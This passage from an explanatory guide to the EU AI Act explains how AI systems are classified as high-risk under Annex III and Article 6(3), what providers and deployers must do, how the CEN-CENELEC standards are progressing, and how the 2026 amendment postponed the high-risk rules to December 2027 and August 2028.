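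The draft's interpretation of recruitment is also broad. It includes a platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need help with a task, and software that targets job adverts at people by age or education. Software that places a job advert on a nursing website for anyone to see is outside the list.

Annex III covers credit scoring of people but not of companies. The Commission would also exclude the assessment of a business owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. This exclusion is questionable, since the owner's savings may be at stake.

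### When a listed use is not high-risk

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it does not pose a significant risk of harm. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting university applications by the level of the course.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
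- It compares human decisions with earlier patterns, such as a teacher's marks with that teacher's usual marking, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim.

The Commission's draft is not entirely consistent about how these conditions relate to risk. Under the draft, the conditions are exhaustive and risk is not assessed separately. But providers must also interpret them narrowly, in light of the principle that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Providers therefore still have to consider how much the system matters to the person affected, even if its task looks procedural.

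The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without evaluating them. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and description does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

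A system can profile people other than its obvious subjects. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to check whether hiring decisions depart from past patterns. That use could qualify for the exemption, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and is high-risk.

Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt. They must document their reasons before the system goes on the market or into service and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that providers must enter. A national authority can ask for the documented reasons, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

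These checks offer limited protection against a provider's mistaken assessment. Authorities can use the register to find exempted systems, but an entry does not mean that anyone has checked the provider's reasoning. An exemption removes deployers' high-risk duties as well as the provider's, so one mistake can leave an applicant without any of the protections for high-risk systems.

### Changing the list

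The Commission can change Annex III by delegated act, which takes less time than amending the law, although Parliament or the Council can block it. The Commission reviews the list every year. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if they pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also add to or modify the conditions for the exemption, as it notes in the general part of the draft.

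A new kind of harm can therefore be difficult to add. If AI companions proved dangerous to lonely people, for example, they might fit none of the eight areas. The Commission would then have to propose an ordinary amendment to the Act, unless a ban or another law already covered them.

### Classifying a CV-screening tool

The Canadian company's CV-screening tool from the previous section was trained on past hiring decisions. It scores each applicant and shows a Dutch employer the top five. A recruiter then decides whom to interview.

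1. **Is it an AI system?** Yes, because it learned from data how to score applicants.
2. **Does the Act cover it?** Yes. The company sells it in the EU, and no exclusion applies.
3. **Is the practice illegal?** No. The answer could change if the tool also read applicants' emotions from video interviews.
4. **Is it high-risk as part of a product?** No. It is standalone software and not part of a regulated product such as a lift or medical device.
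5. **Is its use in Annex III?** Yes. The employment area includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.
6. **Does it meet a condition for the exemption?** No. Scoring applicants is a judgement about them and goes beyond procedure or preparation.
7. **Does it profile people?** Yes. It uses personal data to evaluate their suitability for a job, so the exemption would be unavailable anyway.

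The tool is high-risk even though the recruiter has the final say. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. For example, recruiters who receive 800 applications may never look beyond the first five names.

If the tool scored nobody and only extracted information from CVs, such as degrees and previous employers, into a database that recruiters can search, the answer to step 5 would still be yes, because the use is still recruitment. But the Commission considers such a tool exempt because its function is limited and it has no material effect on who gets the job. The provider must document this assessment and register the tool, but has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

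The boundary is less clear than this example suggests. The draft calls organising CVs a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. In another example, the Commission treats software as high-risk when it searches CV databases using criteria entered by recruiters, such as skills and years of experience, and produces a shortlist. One new feature could turn a searchable database into a shortlisting tool, so its provider would have to reconsider the classification when adding search functions.

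The classification also depends on who uses the tool. If the original software scored vacancies for a jobseeker and showed the results only to that person, it would fall outside Annex III, so the provider would not need an exemption or a register entry, even though the software might use much the same model.

### How many systems are high-risk

When it proposed the Act, the Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tested this by classifying 106 AI systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share of this sample could be between 18% and 58%. The unclear cases mostly concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

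These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because appliedAI worked from a draft of the law before legislators had settled the exemption in Article 6(3), and its sample did not represent all AI in the EU. The large share of unclear cases still suggests that companies could not reliably apply the categories from the text alone. The many examples in the Commission's draft should settle some of these cases. The EU database may eventually show how often providers use the exemption, but it will not include systems that providers wrongly believe fall outside Annex III.

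### General assistants and AI agents

The classification works best for software with a specific purpose. A general assistant can rank CVs, mark essays and assess loan applications, but its provider may not have designed or sold it for any of these uses. Critics can therefore argue that Annex III does not work for general assistants. Classifying them by the provider's description could let a provider avoid the high-risk class with a sentence in its terms of service, while classifying them by ability would make almost every capable assistant high-risk, even when people use it only for harmless tasks such as finding a recipe.

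In the draft, the Commission looks at everything the provider publishes about the system. If the provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, particularly when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's advertising shows a manager using the assistant to choose between applicants. If the provider clearly and consistently excludes recruitment, an employer that sets the assistant up to rank CVs changes the assistant's purpose and can take on the provider's duties.

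This is a good reply to the charge that providers can avoid the rules with a disclaimer. The use stays high-risk whichever product an employer chooses, so employers can't easily avoid the rules by using a general assistant. But the reply stretches the Act's wording. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the draft distinguishes this from foreseeable misuse. The Court of Justice might not accept that a provider intends a use merely because it is foreseeable and the provider failed to exclude it. The reply can also leave a small employer with duties it is poorly equipped to carry out.

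AI agents make the problem harder because they choose many of their own steps. An employer might tell an agent to "find someone for this job", and the agent might search for candidates, compare their CVs and invite three to an interview. The Commission would assess linked components as a single system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. A provider therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing a recruitment agent into search, summary and email modules that each look harmless.

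That principle works for an agent that a company sells for recruitment, but less well for a general agent. The provider has to classify a system before it goes on the market, and a general agent is given the purpose of recruitment only when the employer instructs it. The employer has not rebranded or retrained the agent, and it is unclear whether a single instruction is enough to modify its intended purpose.

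## What a high-risk system must satisfy

Articles 9 to 15 contain seven requirements for high-risk systems, and a provider has to show that its system meets them before selling it. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Much of their wording is general. Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves will follow.

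### Risk management

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to run and document a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are (including when people misuse the system in predictable ways), and update the analysis with data from actual use. It must then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers about them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, and consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

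The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges this or by what measure. In most cases the provider does. The duty covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. For example, the provider of an exam-marking program can work to reduce the program's errors on essays by non-native speakers, but it cannot stop a university from dismissing the staff who hear appeals.

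### Data quality

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test a system. The provider must know where the data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what it is supposed to measure. The provider must also look for gaps and harmful biases in the data and address them. If a system involves no training, these rules cover only the test data.

The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It is often unclear whom they should represent. A bank that trains a credit-scoring system on its past customers knows which of them repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Even data on every past customer would therefore misrepresent the people who apply.

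### Using sensitive data to find bias

To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, a provider usually needs to know who belongs to that minority. Data protection law generally forbids the use of such "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justify the extension on the grounds that deployers can also cause bias and that scoring tools outside the high-risk class can still keep people from public services.

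Article 4a has applied since July 2026, so providers can already use it to prepare. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
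- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but for everyone else Article 4a is only a permission. The ban on access by other parties could be a problem for small companies because, read literally, it might stop them from giving the data to an outside auditor.

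It is also hard to say when sensitive data are "strictly necessary". James Davenport, who leads a European working group on data standards, writes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the group did not standardise the original exception because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and because there was little earlier work on turning phrases like "strictly necessary" into a standard. A provider therefore has to decide for itself. If it uses sensitive data too readily, it may break data protection law, and if it is too cautious, it may miss the bias that Article 10 requires it to look for.

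### Documentation, logs and instructions

The provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and make it available to authorities for ten years. It must be detailed enough for an authority or notified body to assess compliance. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to produce. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover up to €150 million or a balance sheet up to €129 million.

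A high-risk system must also log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists what the logs must at least include, such as the time of each use and the database searched. For other systems, providers have to work out which events are relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Someone who first suspects discrimination a year after a decision may find that the logs no longer exist.

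Deployers must receive clear instructions for use. Under Article 13, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, these must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. But the provider has to describe how well the system works for specific groups only "when appropriate", so an employer may not learn that a tool is less reliable for older applicants.

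### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

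An inspector can easily check whether a system has a stop button, but will struggle to tell whether a caseworker with two minutes per file really considers overriding the system. Whether the caseworker does so depends largely on the deployer, which must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though the Act does not specify how much time they should have.

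### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Under Article 15, a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and withstand attacks, such as attempts to corrupt its training data. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.

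The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy, and the choice of metric can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 students cheat in an exam. A detection program catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the honest students, which is 198 people. It classifies 97.9% of students correctly, yet more than two-thirds of those it flags are innocent. A provider that reported only the overall accuracy would give a university little idea of how to treat an accusation.

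### Quality management and monitoring after sale

Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and changes to the system. These documents must also state which managers and staff are responsible for what. The effort can be proportionate to the company's size. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked companies can comply with some elements in a simplified way. Previously only microenterprises could.

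The provider must also track how its system performs after sale, using a monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use them. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and inform the companies that sell or use it.

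Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Such breaches are harder to notice than deaths or injuries. A rejected loan applicant, for example, sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the bank treats similar people differently. Somebody has to analyse many decisions to detect a pattern of discrimination.

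### What deployers must do

Deployers must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works. If they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must also tell those people. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

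Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt from this assessment.

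The assessment describes how, when and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could affect and what harm it could cause. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Deployers can refer to parts of a data protection impact assessment they have already carried out. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority but do not need its approval. Article 27 sets no level of risk that would rule out using the system.

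On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments, developed with advice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version.

### The right to an explanation

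The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system, again except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

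A lender could tell an applicant that an AI score counted for most of the decision and that recent late payments lowered it. It is less clear whether the lender must explain how the model weighed each factor. The lender may not know, because the provider has to describe the system's technical means of explaining its output only "where applicable". Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs commissioned *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) for businesses that receive requests for explanations.

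It is debatable whether people can already use their right under Article 86. The article has applied since August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

### Who checks compliance

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. It checks its quality management system, documentation and development process.

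Biometric systems can follow the same route only if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise, including while no suitable standards or specifications exist, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. Certificates for Annex III systems last for up to four years, and providers can renew them after a new assessment.

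Any high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes the provider planned for at the first assessment. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas by delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Taking the CV-screening tool to market

Suppose the Canadian company wants to launch its CV-screening tool in the EU in early 2028. If it had launched the tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only if it later changed the tool's design significantly.

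1. **Assess the risks.** The company notes that the tool might copy past discrimination against women and that recruiters may rely too heavily on its ranking. Before testing, it decides how large a difference in scores between equally qualified men and women it will accept. The Act gives no figure.
2. **Check the data.** It examines the past hiring decisions for bias and asks whether Canadian data suit Dutch applicants. Testing for ethnic bias may require sensitive data, under the conditions of Article 4a. Article 4a is not needed for testing by sex, which is not a special category.
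3. **Adapt the tool.** Recruiters get access to the full list, an explanation of each score and a way to change the ranking. The tool logs its scores and the recruiters' changes.
4. **Prepare the documents.** The company writes the technical documentation, the instructions and the monitoring plan, and sets up its quality management system.
5. **Assess and declare conformity.** It carries out the assessment alone, signs the EU declaration of conformity and adds a digital CE marking. By signing, it takes responsibility for compliance.
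6. **Enter the market.** It appoints an authorised representative in the EU and registers the tool in the EU database. The Dutch importer checks that the assessment, documents and marking exist.
7. **Put the tool to use.** The employer trains its recruiters and informs workers' representatives and applicants. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation.

None of these steps requires an outsider to test the tool. The importer checks that the company did the assessment, not whether the tool ranks people fairly. A ministry using the tool must assess its effects on fundamental rights, but a private employer using the same tool must do so only if it provides public services.

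### What compliance costs

In the 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000–7,500, and human oversight would cost deployers €5,000–8,000 a year. A supporting study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS had estimated about €29,000 per system, or 17% of its value, for a company not already doing any of the required work. The Commission reached its lower figure by assuming that companies would do much of this work anyway.

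The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used the study's figures to argue in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also estimated that a small company with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000, mostly to set up a quality management system. Researchers at CEPS replied that the 17% figure was an upper limit for companies starting from nothing and applied only to high-risk systems, not to AI investment in general.

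When it drafted the Act, the Commission expected about 85% of AI systems to face no requirements, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page (2025). This is a good answer to the €31 billion estimate, but a weaker one for a small company that sells one high-risk product and has no quality management system. Much of the compliance cost is fixed, and a large competitor can spread it over more products than a start-up can.

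All these estimates predate the final text, which added duties such as the fundamental rights impact assessment. When the legislators amended the Act in 2026, they found the burden unexpectedly heavy but gave no new figure, so their finding is little help in estimating what compliance will cost once the delayed standards are available.

### Can product-safety methods protect fundamental rights?

The Act requires providers to treat discrimination much as a manufacturer treats an overheating battery, by estimating the risk, reducing it and accepting what remains. Critics argue that this misunderstands fundamental rights, because a right belongs to each person and a low average error rate does not justify a tool rejecting an applicant because of her religion. A provider also cannot foresee every workplace or welfare office that will use its system, and it has a commercial interest in finding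 the risk acceptable. Article 9 does not require providers to consult the people affected.

The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* attributes part of the problem to the Act's purpose. It argues that the provider's duties mainly serve the internal market and the free circulation of AI, and that member states cannot add to them. But it interprets Article 27 as a minimum requirement, which would let national authorities examine a system's effects on rights more rigorously before public bodies use it.

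Defenders of the Act can reply that an "acceptable" risk under Article 9 does not make discrimination legal. The rejected applicant can still sue under equality or data protection law. But she would struggle to prove her case if nobody had tested the tool or kept logs, and courts usually act only after the harm is done. Product-safety methods make providers look for discrimination earlier, while they can still change the design.

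Risk assessment can also consider each right separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), Alessandro Mantelero's advisory note for EU-funded researchers, sets out a method that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, as Rijo reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026). The method uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights, so a benefit to one right cannot hide serious harm to another.

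The defence is most convincing where both provider and deployer must examine the effects on rights, as with a bank's credit scoring. It is less convincing for recruitment by private employers, where the Act leaves most of the assessment to the provider. Wider use of notified bodies would address the provider's conflict of interest, but not the political question of how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

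## Technical standards and the postponed dates

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risks, and leaves the figures and test methods to harmonised standards. Most of these standards are unfinished, which is one of the main reasons the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

### How a standard gains legal effect

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for high-risk AI. Their members are national standards bodies, and in June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In outline, it works like this:

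1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request for the standards it needs.
2. Experts from the national bodies draft the text and try to reach a consensus. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public consultation.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request.
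6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

If the Canadian company tests its CV-screening tool for bias as a cited standard prescribes, an authority that doubts the result needs evidence that the tool breaks the law. Without a standard, the company would have to explain why its own test method was good enough. The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its 2025 request, so following a standard on bias does not show that the tool is secure. Parliament or a member state can still object after a standard is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

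As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, its own technical rules that give the same presumption. It may do this if it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time and if, for example, CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline or a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A provider that does not follow common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they are closer to binding rules than standards are. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

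### One standard cited, the rest unfinished

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, before the legislators had adopted the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. It updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the two bodies missed both dates, as the European Parliamentary Research Service reports.

The second deadline was unrealistic. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. These are basic design questions, and a committee that works by consensus was unlikely to settle them in six months. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up publication, as Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*.

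The first result is EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires. The national bodies approved it in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. It gained legal effect only on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Providers can already use it to prepare, although Article 17 will not bind them until December 2027 at the earliest.

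A company can have good procedures and still sell a CV-screening tool that ranks people unfairly, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its case when it says the standard "changes everything". The standards on data and bias, which bear most directly on fairness, had still not reached public consultation in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

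| Subject | Draft standard | Stage on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | In consultation until 16 July |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, new vote to follow |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, consultation planned for September |
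| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, consultation planned for September |

In late October, every standard except EN 18286 was still under development. EN 18286 took about a year from consultation to citation. If the standards on bias and data went to consultation in September 2026 as planned and take equally long, the Commission could cite them around September 2027, about three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. They could easily take longer, because people disagree more about fairness than about management procedures.

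The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Instead, it points providers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Why one set of standards for every sector is hard to write

EN 18286 is not specific to any sector. This can work for quality management, because a bank and a software company can keep records and assign responsibilities in much the same way. Measuring how well a system works is harder to standardise across sectors. When a border gate compares a face with a passport photo, there is a correct answer, so testers can count the mistakes. An exam-marking program can only be checked against the marks of teachers, who disagree with one another.

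One accuracy threshold for both systems would make little sense. A standard could instead require each provider to choose and justify a suitable measure. Such a standard would fit every sector, but a provider could follow it and still not know whether its results were good enough.

The Commission's assessment criteria leave JTC 21 little room for such a compromise. A standard should be clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a committee could turn "appropriate" accuracy into a reproducible test without interpreting "appropriate".

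Existing international standards have not solved the problem either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers management systems for AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its purpose and concept of risk are fundamentally different. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. For example, a recruitment tool that disadvantages older applicants without anyone noticing may put them at serious risk while posing little risk to the company's objectives.

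The 2026 amendment is a small step towards more specific standards, which would give providers more to test against. The Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. According to the recitals, these should build on the general standards once the Commission has cited those. A manufacturer of medical devices may therefore have to wait first for the general standards and then for the combined ones.

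### Private bodies and questions of rights

The European Ombudsman observed in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. These organisations are unelected and follow their own internal rules.

The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation. It argued that the drafting of harmonised standards should be open and accountable because the Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, that these standards are part of EU law. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also claimed that a few large companies dominate the work.

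The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect before citation. It argued that the court's 2024 ruling, which requires public access to cited standards, does not extend to drafts or minutes, and that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This interpretation is not settled law because, as the Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the court did not decide whether the public interest also requires disclosure of documents from the drafting process. Under the Commission's interpretation, people can comment on a draft during the consultation, but they cannot find out who argued for a particular threshold or who that person works for.

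The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, also leads the working group on risk and quality management.

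The survey gives only a partial answer. The Commission has no official statistics and cannot see who employs the experts, and some "independent" experts may have clients in industry. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because large companies can pay staff to attend every meeting. The European Trade Union Confederation, by comparison, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, not just AI.

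The Commission's review before citation is a good safeguard against a standard that contradicts the Act, but a weaker one where the Act leaves a question open. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements, and many different thresholds could count as "appropriate".

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures. The finding concerns only the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether private organisations should be making these choices.

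Critics of the system still need an alternative. Common specifications would let the Commission, which answers to Parliament, set the thresholds, but it would need to find the technical expertise and would lose the consensus it values in standards. Without standards or common specifications, each provider would choose its own threshold until an authority or court objected, which is even less democratic than leaving the choice to a standards committee.

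### How the 2026 amendment passed

By the autumn of 2025 CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines, and the first high-risk rules were less than a year away. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which the Commission published on 19 November, would have started the high-risk rules some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies can plan around them, but the rules will apply then even if the standards are not ready.

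Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after a dispute over how far the Act should apply to regulated products. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June, according to a footnote in the text from the Council of the EU, though the European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

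The process took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. It ended six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply. If it had taken a week longer, providers would have been legally bound by rules the legislators had already agreed to postpone.

### What applies now and what comes later

The table shows the position on 6 December 2026.

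| Date | What starts to apply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the eight original bans | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; duty to mark output for generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | Applies |
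| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox in operation; general-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply | To come |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | To come |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the products in Annex I | To come |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market must comply | To come |

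The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of their providers and deployers. It is sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems, whose rules were already due a year after those for Annex III. Providers of image, audio, video and text generators that were on the market before August 2026 got only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks.

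### Systems that are already on the market

Article 111 contains a grace period for high-risk systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply. The rules will apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly. The 2026 amendment's recitals explain that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can continue to sell others afterwards without extra requirements or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

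Suppose a company develops a program that sets prices for health insurance, which is an Annex III use, and sells it to one insurer in November 2027. In 2029 it sells the same program to ten more insurers. The high-risk requirements on data, logging and human oversight do not apply to any of these sales, and the insurers have no high-risk duties as deployers. A competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 must meet all the requirements.

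The first company loses this advantage if it significantly changes the design, for instance by adding a model that sets prices from data on customers' shopping habits. It must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not count as a significant change. Retraining the same model every year on recent claims is harder to judge. The original Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", so the answer may depend on whether retraining changes the program's behaviour enough to affect compliance.

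Systems intended for public authorities, such as a program that a benefits office uses to check claims, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them. The private insurers' program has no such deadline, so the insurers' customers could remain without the Act's high-risk protections for as long as its design stays the same. The bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

The grace period spares companies from rebuilding products designed before the rules applied, and most software changes often enough to lose the exemption eventually. But it also gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. A provider that discovers bias in an exempt system might hesitate to redesign it, since a thorough correction could make the system subject to all the requirements.

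### Was the delay justified?

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the dates because standards, common specifications, guidance and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. They said that keeping the original dates would have risked a large increase in compliance costs. In the recitals, they also maintained that they were not lowering the level of protection.

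The argument about costs is reasonable. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret Article 15, but a small one may get it wrong and have to start again when the standard is published. Without standards, providers of biometric systems would also have needed a notified body, and there might not have been enough of them. But the Act never made standards a condition for compliance. Providers could have kept logs, drafted instructions and tested their data without standards, and the legislators could have started with these simpler duties.

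The delay is a loss of rights for people assessed by high-risk systems, as its critics argue. Someone who applies for a job in early 2027 cannot rely on the Act's requirements for data quality or human oversight. Equality and data protection law still apply, but legislators adopted the Act partly because they considered existing law insufficient.

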